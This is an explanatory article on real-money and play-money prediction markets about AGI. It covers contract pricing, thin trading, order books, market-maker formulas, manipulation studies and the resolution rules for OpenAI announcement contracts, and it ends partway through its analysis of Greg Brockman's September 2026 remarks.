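# Real-money and play-money prediction markets on the arrival of AGI

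## What a prediction market is and what AGI markets ask

A prediction market is a venue where people buy and sell contracts on whether a stated event will happen. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, to whoever is right, and its price moves as people trade. Forecasters are interested in the price because it can serve as a running estimate of how likely the event is. Most trading is on sports, elections and cryptocurrency prices. A small group of contracts concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Traders bet on when AGI will arrive, whether a company will announce it, and whether it will trigger a clause in a commercial agreement.

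Journalists and researchers now quote these AGI prices as forecasts. How far a price should be treated as a forecast depends on market mechanics that a headline percentage leaves out, starting with the contract.

### One contract, two sides

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI before 2030, and a Yes share costs 30 cents. The buyer makes a 70-cent profit if a company does so and loses her 30 cents if none does.

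Now say she thinks the chance is 40%. Her expected profit is 0.40 × 70 cents minus 0.60 × 30 cents, or 10 cents per contract. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would expect to lose 10 cents per contract, and should stay away or take the other side. In general, a trader whose own probability is *p* expects to gain *p* − *q* from buying Yes at price *q*, which is zero when the two are equal.

People read a contract's price as a probability. At 30 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is above 30% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) says a 40-cent Yes is "meant to represent" a 40% chance. This cautious wording is justified because traders disagree and those who stake more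 have more influence, so the price is a compromise weighted by money and need not match any one person's opinion.

The other side of the bet is a No contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. For every Yes bought at 30 cents, someone pays 70 cents for the No, and the winner receives the combined dollar. Kalshi, the largest US venue, requires traders to cover their full potential loss in advance, according to UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, a summary of reporting by Fortune.

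A Yes and a No are together worth exactly $1 whatever happens, so the pair should cost about $1. If Yes sold at 30 cents and No at 65, anyone could buy both for 95 cents and make a guaranteed 5 cents at resolution, when the venue decides the outcome and pays the winners. Traders look for such gaps and soon close them by buying both sides. In practice the pair usually costs slightly more than $1, because sellers ask a little more than buyers bid (the difference is the spread) and the venue may charge a fee.

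At a sportsbook, by contrast, the house sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet. On an exchange, traders set the price through competing bids and offers, and the venue stays neutral. The US regulator relies heavily on this distinction, as National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”* explains. It also matters for forecasting, because an exchange price reflects what traders will pay, while a bookmaker's odds also reflect what the house wants to earn.

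### Where people trade

Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. In a March notice, the CFTC (2026) restated that a prediction market offering such contracts to the general public must register as a "designated contract market", a status it first gave a prediction market in February 2004. Kalshi accepts users aged 18 and over, and Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, reported new protections on Kalshi for those aged 18 to 20. When a contract comes due, a Kalshi staff member judges whether the event met the written rules.

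Polymarket has two venues. Its international platform operates outside CFTC regulation. Traders there bet and are paid in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, so a price of 30 cents means the same as it does on Kalshi. The company has faced legal trouble over Americans trading on this platform, which they can still reach by masking their location. They can trade legally on Polymarket US, which opened in late 2025 under CFTC regulation. Its share of Polymarket's total volume grew from 4% in January 2026 to 39% in July, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

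Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA, according to *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting. Holders stake their coins and vote on what happened. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority, and the truth is the most obvious answer for strangers to agree on. In the column's assessment, this works most of the time.

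Manifold uses play money called mana (written Ṁ), so nobody can earn a living by trading there. New users get some mana for free, and anyone with an account can trade or create a market, which its creator then usually resolves. Users can post a question within minutes, even one that no regulated exchange would bother to list, and they have posted many kinds of questions about AGI.

Metaculus has no trading. People state a probability, and the site scores them for accuracy once the outcome is known, with their record at stake. For instance, RyanBeck (2024) asked on the site whether a major AI laboratory would claim to have developed AGI in 2025, and around 20 November 2025 the forecast stood at 1%. Metaculus is a useful comparison for the markets because its forecasts do not depend on anyone's willingness to tie up cash.

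Real-money prediction markets have grown very quickly. Pew, using data from the data firm The Block, puts the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at $0.8 billion in July 2024 and $53 billion in July 2026, followed by a slight fall to $47 billion in August. Kalshi accounted for about $40 billion of the July 2026 total. Gouker put Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion, of which about $68 billion involved parlays, bets that pay only if several outcomes all occur. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-written news item that credits the venture investor a16z, gives a higher monthly figure of $123.6 billion for October. That figure is notional, which normally means that each contract is counted at its full payout rather than the price paid, so it should not be treated as a continuation of Pew's series.

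Very little of this money is bet on AI. Sports made up 79% of the July volume in Pew's data, and everything outside sports, politics and cryptocurrency came to about 5%. AGI contracts are a small part of that 5%. Astral Codex Ten lists "Will scaling get us all the way to AGI?" among the questions that important disagreements depend on. It suggests that venues neglect such questions because sports betting is so profitable and because many of the questions take years to resolve, depend on other events or are hard to judge.

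The legal status of prediction markets remains unsettled. US states argue that the sports contracts are illegal gambling. One federal appeals court has found that such contracts are probably "swaps", a class of derivative under federal jurisdiction, and two others have found that they probably are not. On 9 October 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule that would expressly classify event contracts as swaps, according to Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026). The agency argues, among other things, that a swap need only concern an event with a *potential* economic consequence. An AGI announcement would meet that test more easily than a football score. But AGI contracts trade on the same venue as sports contracts, and a ruling that damaged Kalshi's main business would probably affect them too.

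### Three different events

"AGI by 2030" sounds like one question. The contracts that go by that sort of name pay on three quite different things.

Some markets pay out when an AI system passes a test. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard in the leading school mathematics competition by the end of 2025. Capability markets on AGI work the same way, but with a broader test or several tests at once. Even the olympiad test left room for argument. One trader held that a new model could fairly take the latest paper after the event, provided it had never seen the questions.

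Other contracts pay when a company makes a statement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a crypto-wallet page, reproduces a Kalshi contract that resolves to Yes if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. The undated page shows a price of 44% for that deadline and 26% for an announcement before 2028. OpenAI is the source used to resolve the contract, so nobody has to check whether its claim is true.

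The remaining kind of market pays when AGI, or a declaration of it, has a legal effect. From 2019, OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. One Manifold user based a market partly on that arrangement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* would pay on an outright claim by the end of 2025, or if OpenAI excluded a particular system from Microsoft's licence. An undated copy shows the market at 19%. A trader complained in the comments that it could resolve to Yes even if everyone agreed that no AGI existed, just because OpenAI wanted to get out of a contract.

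A company might announce AGI years before or after its system passes the tests in a capability market. One laboratory's system might pass every test in 2028 while its lawyers keep the word "AGI" out of press releases until 2031. A rival might announce AGI in 2027 to impress investors, with a system that fails the same tests for another five years. Traders disagreed about what counted in Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* One argued for No because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that, for this market, OpenAI only had to make the claim.

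The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows that the legal arrival of AGI can differ greatly from the technical one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the clause changed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a financial test instead, which required systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. Very profitable narrow products might meet that test, while a highly capable general system might fail it if it were too expensive.

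The terms changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI published a version under which the company would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A contract on the announcement would have paid out when OpenAI declared AGI, and a contract on the trigger only if the panel verified the declaration. In April 2026 the two companies made their payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The trigger, one of the three events, may therefore never happen, however capable the systems become.

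The price on one event is therefore little guide to the probability of another. In an undated article, apparently from late 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders saw even odds on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036. Someone could hold both views without contradiction, and could also believe that an announcement in the following year is fairly likely but AGI itself is decades away.

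### When a price equals a probability

Even when the event is clearly defined, a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% probability only if four conditions hold. They are easiest to see in a market that meets them. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, uses an imaginary contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on 15 March 2026, with Yes priced at 75 cents.

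A price of 75 cents means a 75% chance only if there is enough trading. People with money and some knowledge of the weather must be watching, so that somebody is tempted to correct a wrong price. If there are only a few traders, one clumsy order can move the price, and nobody may bother to move it back.

Resolution has to be clear as well. A snow gauge can settle a bet on snowfall, but Polymarket's market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit required judgment. Traders staked over $100 million, he appeared in a jacket that might or might not have qualified, and the voters deciding the outcome changed sides several times before they settled on No, according to Astral Codex Ten. Late in such a market, the price partly reflects how traders expect the voters to decide. A venue can also intervene. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei,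 would lose power, then cancelled and refunded the bets after air strikes killed him, according to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*.

A contract's price can be read as a probability only if waiting for the payout costs traders nothing. A trader who buys a snow contract for 75 cents the day before it settles gives up a negligible amount of interest. Over a longer wait, she would want a discount for tying up her money, which would lower the price.

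Finally, a dollar has to be worth the same to the trader in every outcome. This holds for snow, since a dollar buys the same groceries after a snowstorm as after a dry day. It fails for fire insurance, because homeowners willingly pay more than the odds justify for a payout that arrives when they need it most. Estimating the chance of a fire directly from the premium would therefore give too high a number, even if every homeowner knew the true risk.

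Markets on AGI strain all four conditions.

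## How little money is traded, and what that does to prices

Enough trading is the easiest of those conditions to check, because venues publish their trading volumes. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had a 24-hour trading volume of $10 on 18 May 2026 and a total of $68,800 since it opened, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), which republishes Polymarket's data. *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), from ClearMarket, a similar tracker, put the total at $78,330 on 3 June. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* still showed $78,000 in mid-June, from 504 traders.

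Kalshi's contracts have attracted more money, though not much more. An undated summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki gives a total of $571,000 for the whole series on when OpenAI will announce AGI. That would be about one seventy-thousandth of Kalshi's volume for July 2026. Kalshi also runs a series on an announcement by any company, and PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) copies its prices.

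The table compares these contracts with a busy market on which company will have the best AI model. A dash means the tracker gives no figure.

| Contract | Date | Yes price | Spread | Volume to date | Traders | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces before 2027 | Undated | 15¢ | – | – | – | Solflare |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces before 2028 | Undated | 26¢ | – | – | – | Solflare |
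| Kalshi: OpenAI announces before 2030 | Undated | 44¢ | – | – | – | Solflare |
| Kalshi: OpenAI series as a whole | Undated | 31¢ (before 2028), 45¢ (before 2030) | – | $571,000 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Kalshi: any company announces before 2031 | 28 March 2026 | 62¢ | – | – | – | PredictMarketCap |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces by end of 2025 | Last trades | 0.1¢ | – | $358,000 | 1,000 | Struct |
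| Polymarket: OpenAI announces by end of 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 14¢ | 1¢ | $68,800 | – | Orrery |
| Polymarket: the same contract | Mid-June 2026 | 12–13¢ | – | $78,000 | 504 | Struct |
| Polymarket: Anthropic has the best model at end of June 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | 85¢ | – | $1.82 million | – | Struct |

The round figure of 1,000 traders may be the most that Struct displays.

The contract on Anthropic having the best model had 23 times the volume of the AGI contract beside it. Even the matching contract on Alibaba, which traders had written off, had $634,000. A bet on which model would lead on 13 June drew $59,300, nearly as much as the AGI contract's lifetime total. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. People are clearly willing to bet on AI when the answer arrives within weeks, and one reason they avoid longer questions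 is that their money would be tied up for years. The 2025 AGI contract also did not stand out on its own venue, where a market on whether Andrew Yang would win the Democratic primary for mayor of New York City took $800,000, according to Struct.

Volume also overstates how much money is at stake. If one person buys a contract for 12 cents, sells it the next day and the new owner sells it again, all three trades add to volume while the amount at stake stays the same. Open interest, the value of the contracts people still hold, would be a better measure, but these trackers do not report it.

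### How an order book sets a price

Kalshi and Polymarket both match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell. A trade happens when someone accepts one. Suppose that in some AGI contract the best buyer offers 12 cents each for up to 2,000 Yes contracts, while the best seller asks 15 cents each for 300 and another asks 17 cents each for 400 more. A newcomer who wants 500 contracts at once buys 300 at 15 cents and 200 at 17 cents, for a total of $79. If the previous trade was a sale to the 12-cent buyer, a site that displays the last trade now shows 17% instead of 12%.

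In a busy market other traders would refill the book within seconds, but in a quiet one the 17 cents may stay on display for days. That figure is the price of the last trade, which neither party may still be willing to repeat. If bad news arrives, sellers may cut their asking price to 9 cents, but the displayed price will stay at 17 until somebody trades. Polymarket partly avoids this problem, according to its documentation, by displaying the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask and using the last trade only when the gap between them exceeds 10 cents. But in a thin market anyone can shift the midpoint by posting a small offer that nobody accepts.

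There is little trading in these markets. In mid-June, Struct's 25 most recent entries for the 2026 contract covered six days and totaled about $276, with some trades counted twice because Struct often lists both sides. Two accounts made 14 of the 25 entries. Struct's longer list from May has 50 entries over roughly three days, 16 of them from one account, which sold Yes at 15 cents and bought it at 12 about a day later.

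The account appears to have been acting as a market maker, selling at 15 cents to people in a hurry to buy, buying at 12 cents from people in a hurry to sell, and keeping the difference. Somebody following only the prices would have seen the chance of an announcement fall by three points, or a fifth, but such a fall can occur without anyone changing their mind about OpenAI.

The same reasoning applies to a spread. If buyers bid 40 cents and sellers ask 49, someone who puts the chance at 42% or 47% has no reason to buy at 49 or sell at 40. A site will report "45%", but the quotes show only that nobody has found it worthwhile to make either trade. Even a 3-cent spread matters on a low-priced contract, since 15% is a quarter higher than 12%. Fees widen the range further. In one of the May trades the buyer paid 11.0 cents and the seller received 10.6, presumably because the venue kept the rest.

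The spread Orrery recorded on 18 May was narrower, at 1 cent. But a spread reflects only the best offer on each side, and one person bidding for ten contracts can produce a spread that small. Visible offers at all prices totalled $9,100, and Orrery warns on its page that "small orders can move the line".

### A later deadline cannot be less likely

Kalshi's series on any company offers a way of checking prices that needs no opinion about AI. A company that announces AGI before April 2028 has also announced it before July 2028. So as long as the rules differ only in their dates, the July contract must be worth at least as much as the April one. Here are the prices in two snapshots, the undated one from Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

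| Any company announces AGI before | PredictMarketCap, 28 March 2026 | Solflare, undated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2028 | 51% | – |
| 1 July 2028 | 48% | – |
| 1 January 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| 1 January 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| 1 January 2031 | 62% | 73% |

The March prices fail the test, since they imply a chance of minus 3% that the first announcement comes between April and July 2028. The rest of the column passes, but the chances it implies are hard to believe. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives an 8% chance of a first announcement in the second half of 2028, 1% in all of 2029 and 5% in 2030. The other snapshot reverses the pattern, with 7% for 2029 and 2% for 2030. AI progress or corporate publicity seems unlikely to explain the first pattern, or both together. If each price can be off by half its spread, the difference between two prices can be off by 3 points when both spreads are 3 cents,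 and by 9 points when both are 9 cents. The differences between these prices therefore mostly reflect the spreads, which makes them a poor guide to the most likely year.

Traders should have a reason to correct a violation. At the March prices, a trader could buy Yes for July 2028 at 48 cents and No for April 2028 at 49 cents, paying 97 cents for the pair. If a company announced AGI before April, the July Yes would pay her $1. If the announcement came between the two dates, both contracts would pay. If no company announced AGI before July, the April No would pay her $1. She would receive at least $1 in every case, so she appears to have a guaranteed profit of at least 3 cents.

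But Kalshi charges a fee for accepting a standing offer. Under its standard formula, the fee is 7 cents multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the price in dollars. Near even odds, the fee is about 1.75 cents per contract, or 3.5 cents for the pair. That raises her cost from 97 cents to 100.5 cents, so instead of a sure profit she faces a possible loss of half a cent. So the March violation could have been real, with live offers on both sides, and still have persisted because removing it was not profitable.

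A larger violation appeared in June 2026, when one tracker showed 53% for an announcement before October 2027 and 46% for one before January 2031. Buying Yes on the later date and No on the earlier one would have cost 93 cents, or about 96.5 with fees, and returned $1 by October 2027, so fees don't explain the gap. If no company had announced AGI by then, the trader would also have kept the Yes contract, which ran for another three years and three months. The gap's persistence is evidence that nobody was actually offering to trade at those prices.

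One of the figures may have been an old trade, left on display after the offers around it had moved, or the tracker may have been showing the midpoints of wide spreads. Suppose buyers bid 49 cents and sellers asked 57 for the October 2027 contract, while the January 2031 contract stood at 42 bid and 50 asked. The midpoints would be 53 and 46, which match the displayed prices. But buying No on the first contract would cost 51 cents and Yes on the second 50 cents, a total of $1.01 before fees, so the pair would offer no guaranteed profit. Only a record of Kalshi's order book at that moment could show which explanation is right, or rule out a copying error. Trackers do make such errors. PredictMarketCap, for example, gives a deadline of July 2026 in its headline and one of January 2031 in the rule beneath it.

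Even a real pricing error may be too small to be worth correcting. A trader who could buy 100 such pairs at 96.5 cents each would make a guaranteed profit of $3.50. The professional firms that keep related prices consistent in large markets have no reason to assign anyone to this one.

### Markets that always quote a price

An order book needs somebody on the other side. An automated market maker removes that need by using a formula to quote a price at all times, with a sponsor's money covering the losses. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. If traders have bought *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts so far, the price of Yes is

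*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

Each purchase of Yes raises *y* and so makes the next contract slightly dearer. The sponsor chooses the number *b*, which sets how slowly the price moves. Adding up the cost of all the small steps, someone who buys Yes until the price has risen from *p* to *p*′ pays

*b* · ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*′)).

With *b* = $1,000, moving the price from 14% to 30% costs a trader $1,000 × ln(0.86/0.70), or about $206. She receives 968 Yes contracts, at an average of 21 cents each.

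The sponsor's loss is limited. If the market opens at 50%, traders push it up to *p*′ and the event happens, the sponsor pays out *b* · ln(*p*′/0.5) more than it has collected. Since *p*′ cannot exceed 1, the loss cannot exceed *b* · ln 2, or $693 here. The same limit applies if the event does not happen. The usual statement of the rule leaves out that the limit depends on the opening price. With a more realistic opening price of 14%, the sponsor of an AGI market could lose up to *b* · ln(1/0.14), about $1,966, if a company announced AGI, and up to $151 if none did.

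The sponsor is in effect buying information, because traders profit by moving the price towards the truth. It can also make the price harder to manipulate, but this is expensive. To make the move from 14% to 30% cost $100,000, the sponsor would need to set *b* at about $486,000. Its greatest possible loss would then be $337,000 if the market opened at even odds, or $955,000 if it opened at 14%.

Manifold uses a different formula, based on a pool of contracts. If a market's creator opens it at 50% with Ṁ1,000, the site turns that money into 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No contracts. A trader who then bets Ṁ1,000 on Yes adds another 1,000 of each, making 2,000 and 2,000. The number of Yes contracts in the pool multiplied by the number of No contracts must stay at its original value, here one million. So the pool keeps all 2,000 No contracts and 500 Yes contracts, and the trader receives the other 1,500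 Yes contracts. The price is the share of No contracts in the pool, now 2,000 out of 2,500, or 80%.

For markets that open at other probabilities, Manifold keeps *Y*^*s* · *N*^(1 − *s*) constant instead, where *Y* and *N* are the pool's holdings and *s* is the opening probability. In the even-odds pool above, a trader would need to spend about Ṁ251 to move the probability from 14% to 30%. The creator can lose at most the Ṁ1,000 she put in.

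Either formula lets people buy when nobody else is selling, but it doesn't ensure that the price is accurate, because the price stays where the last trade left it until somebody trades again.

### Could someone buy a higher probability?

If $206 can move a market from 14% to 30%, someone might spend it to get a headline. An AI company raising money or a campaigner trying to alarm legislators could gain far more from the reported figure than the bet would cost. Experiments on this kind of manipulation have often had reassuring results.

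In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran a laboratory market in an asset that could be worth one of three amounts. Each trader received a clue that ruled out one wrong value, so together they had enough information to work out the right one. In some sessions the experimenters paid half the traders extra for a higher market price. These manipulators bid higher, but the final prices were no less accurate than in the sessions without them. The other traders offset the predictable upward bias by adjusting the prices at which they would accept a deal.

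*A Manipulator Can Aid Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theoretical argument that a would-be manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. Someone who trades for reasons other than profit loses money to whoever corrects the price, and the prospect of winning that money attracts better-informed traders.

Early field experiments had similar results. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, cancelled them before the race, and found no systematic effect on the odds. For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential campaign. Prices moved at first but reverted within hours.

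Many people follow a US election or a horse race, however, and the result comes soon. The closest study to the AGI case is *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, in which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shocked the prices of 817 Manifold markets and tracked them hourly. The effect faded somewhat but was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Polymarket's AGI contract has few traders and little volume. Forecasting sites publish probabilities for AGI, but rarely for the exact event on which a contract pays.

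The laboratory result also depended on traders having clues that together revealed the answer. Nobody, except perhaps a few insiders, has a clue that rules out an announcement in 2029. An honest trader who sees the price jump from 14% to 30% cannot easily tell whether the buyer is a manipulator or someone with new information, and executives' remarks have moved these prices before.

Suppose she is still sure that 14% is right. In the logarithmic market with *b* = $1,000, she would have to buy 968 No contracts for $762 to push the price back down, with an expected profit of $70. That 9% return might be acceptable if the contract settles in six months. If it settles in 2031, the return is less than 2% a year, and she would lose the whole $762 if she were wrong. So she has little reason to correct the price, even though the theory that manipulation attracts its own correction is sound.

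The same imbalance exists in an order book, because a contract at 12 cents is cheap to buy and expensive to bet against. The largest trade in Struct's May list was a purchase of 2,107 No contracts at 88 cents, for about $1,860. The traders on the other side needed only $253, and the price held at 12 cents. Had someone instead bought 2,107 Yes contracts for $253, the traders on the other side would have needed $1,854. It therefore costs less to push a low AGI probability up than to push it back down, which would help anyone trying to make AGI look imminent, though this is not evidence that anyone has rigged an AGI market.

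## Markets on a company announcing AGI

A trader in an announcement contract has to predict what a company will say, who will say it, and whether the people who settle the market will think it counts. Venues word these contracts differently, so the same remark could pay out on one venue but not another. Traders faced this problem on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's president told reporters that he personally thought the company had reached AGI.

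### Three sets of rules

Polymarket's 2026 contract pays if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The main evidence is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but the rules, which ClearMarket reproduces, also allow "a consensus of credible reporting". They don't define AGI, and they don't establish which source prevails if the company and the press disagree. ClearMarket, which grades contracts on how clearly they can be settled, gave this one a C, partly because of that omission.

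Kalshi's contract on OpenAI has an even shorter rule. According to the copy on Solflare, it pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has "attained AGI", with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". The rule does not mention representatives or newspapers.

Kalshi wrote much more detailed rules for its series on whether any company will announce AGI. According to Solflare, a company must "officially" announce AGI after the market opens and state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" do not count on their own. Kalshi can verify the announcement from the company itself or from about 20 other listed sources, mostly news organisations, and it bars their employees from trading.

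The rules also limit which companies count. A private firm qualifies only if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. Without this limit, a trader holding Yes contracts could register a company, put up a web page announcing AGI and claim the payout. A small start-up seeking publicity would still qualify if two of those sources had profiled it.

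The table applies the three rules to imaginary statements, using the most natural reading of the wording. The venues might read it differently.

| Statement before the deadline | Polymarket: OpenAI | Kalshi: OpenAI | Kalshi: any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI writes on its website that it has achieved AGI | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| OpenAI's chief executive says so for the company in an interview, and OpenAI publishes nothing | Pays | Arguable | Probably pays |
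| OpenAI publishes a claim to have built an "AGI-level" system | Arguable | Arguable | Does not pay |
| Google officially announces that it has achieved AGI | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| Nvidia's chief executive says that OpenAI has achieved AGI | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| OpenAI's system outperforms people at most work, but the company avoids the term | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

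The interview is a difficult case for Kalshi's OpenAI contract. A strict reader would want a document from OpenAI, while a looser one would count the chief executive's words as a statement by the company.

This difference in scope helps to explain why Solflare's undated copies show 44% for OpenAI before 2030 and 71% for any company, a price that depends partly on how many firms would want the publicity. If the copies date from about the same time and traders expected Kalshi to judge both contracts alike, traders saw a 27% chance that another company would announce AGI before 2030 and OpenAI would not.

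### How each venue decides

Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA's "optimistic oracle", a system that accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. Under the usual settings in Polymarket's documentation, it works as follows:

1. A proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. For this contract, ClearMarket lists the proposers as "whitelisted", meaning that only approved accounts can take this step.
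2. Other people have about two hours to challenge the answer by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and Polymarket pays the winners.
3. A first challenge leads to a new round of proposals. If somebody challenges the answer in that round too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's cryptocurrency.
4. The holders discuss the evidence and then vote over about two days. They submit their votes in secret and reveal them afterwards, which makes it harder to copy the majority. The winner of the dispute recovers the bond and receives part of the loser's.

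The voters can also answer that the question came too early. If someone proposed Yes in September and the voters disagreed, they would normally choose this answer, and trading would continue because OpenAI could still make an announcement before the end of the year. The market can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is Yes.

This gives people who hold Yes a reason to propose Yes on the basis of a doubtful statement. Suppose a trader owns 2,000 Yes contracts, which he expects to be worthless unless the voters accept some ambiguous remark. By proposing Yes he risks $750 to win $2,000, which is worthwhile if he thinks his chance of success is above about 27%. The approved list makes such attempts harder, since he would have to persuade someone on it to make the proposal. Polymarket can also publish a clarification of its rules while a market is open, and the voters generally follow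 it.

Kalshi's staff decide the outcome from the named sources, without a token vote. They do so either when the event appears to have occurred or when the deadline passes. Kalshi's standard contract terms also let it open a review before paying, at its sole discretion. A trader who disagrees can complain to Kalshi or the CFTC, or go to court, but cannot post a bond to force a vote.

Kalshi and Polymarket can therefore reach different decisions about the same event. During the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. The law firm Steptoe reports that Polymarket decided she had "performed" and settled its contract as Yes, while Kalshi interpreted its terms more conservatively. Trading volume was more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket. The show was recorded, and the disagreement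 was only about what "performed" meant. The AGI contracts depend on the meaning of "announce" and also of "AGI", which has no agreed definition.

### The 2025 contract and the jump in March 2026

Polymarket's contract for 2025 had the same wording apart from the date, and it resolved to No. In one of the last trades that Struct lists, a holder sold 1,750 Yes contracts for a total of $1.75.

The price of the 2026 contract reportedly rose from about 15% to 30% in March after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved. His statement could not settle the contract because he does not speak for OpenAI.

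Huang's claim was also narrower than it sounded. On a podcast, Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Sherwood News, he pointed out that Fridman had not specified how long the company had to last, and imagined an AI system creating a popular app that soon went out of business. His example was Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The quote spread more widely without this context, for instance in the headline of Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

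A move from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 2.4. For the remark to justify that move, a trader would have to think it 2.4 times as likely if OpenAI was going to announce AGI in 2026 as if it was not. That ratio seems far too large, because Huang had reasons to talk about AGI whatever OpenAI was planning. A smaller increase is defensible, because a company may find it easier to claim AGI once a prominent executive has done so without much embarrassment.

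The price later fell, to 14% on Orrery by 18 May and 12% on ClearMarket by 3 June. Some decline was to be expected, because the chance of an announcement before a fixed deadline shrinks as time passes without one. If traders had thought an announcement equally likely on every remaining day, a price of 30% at the end of March would have fallen to about 25% by 18 May, so the passage of time doesn't explain the other 11 points of the drop on Orrery.

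The contract's price doubled and then fell back without any announcement from OpenAI, most plausibly because traders overreacted and later corrected the price. It took little money to move the price, and some buyers may have confused "an executive says AGI is here" with "OpenAI announces AGI". Others may have understood the difference and bought in the hope of selling to people who did not. The price history does not show which of these motives drove the trades.

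### What OpenAI's president said on 3 September

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the press briefing that people might one day look back on Astra as the point when AGI arrived, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

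He was most definite when a reporter asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He replied that he personally thought "we're there", according to the Israeli news site ynet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, also quotes him as leaving it "up to the reader to decide for themselves".

Reporters also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the company's old agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from the technology site The New Stack and sums up the answer to whether AGI had arrived as "yes-ish". The Swiss newspaper Blick reported in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that Brockman had dodged the question.

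OpenAI's written material was more restrained. Business Standard reported that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account did not use the term. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported that he added he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term".

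### Did that count as an announcement?

The best argument for Yes is the wording of Polymarket's rule. Brockman is clearly an official representative of OpenAI, and he was speaking at a company briefing. When asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that in his opinion it had. The rule does not require a formal or written declaration, or Altman's agreement.

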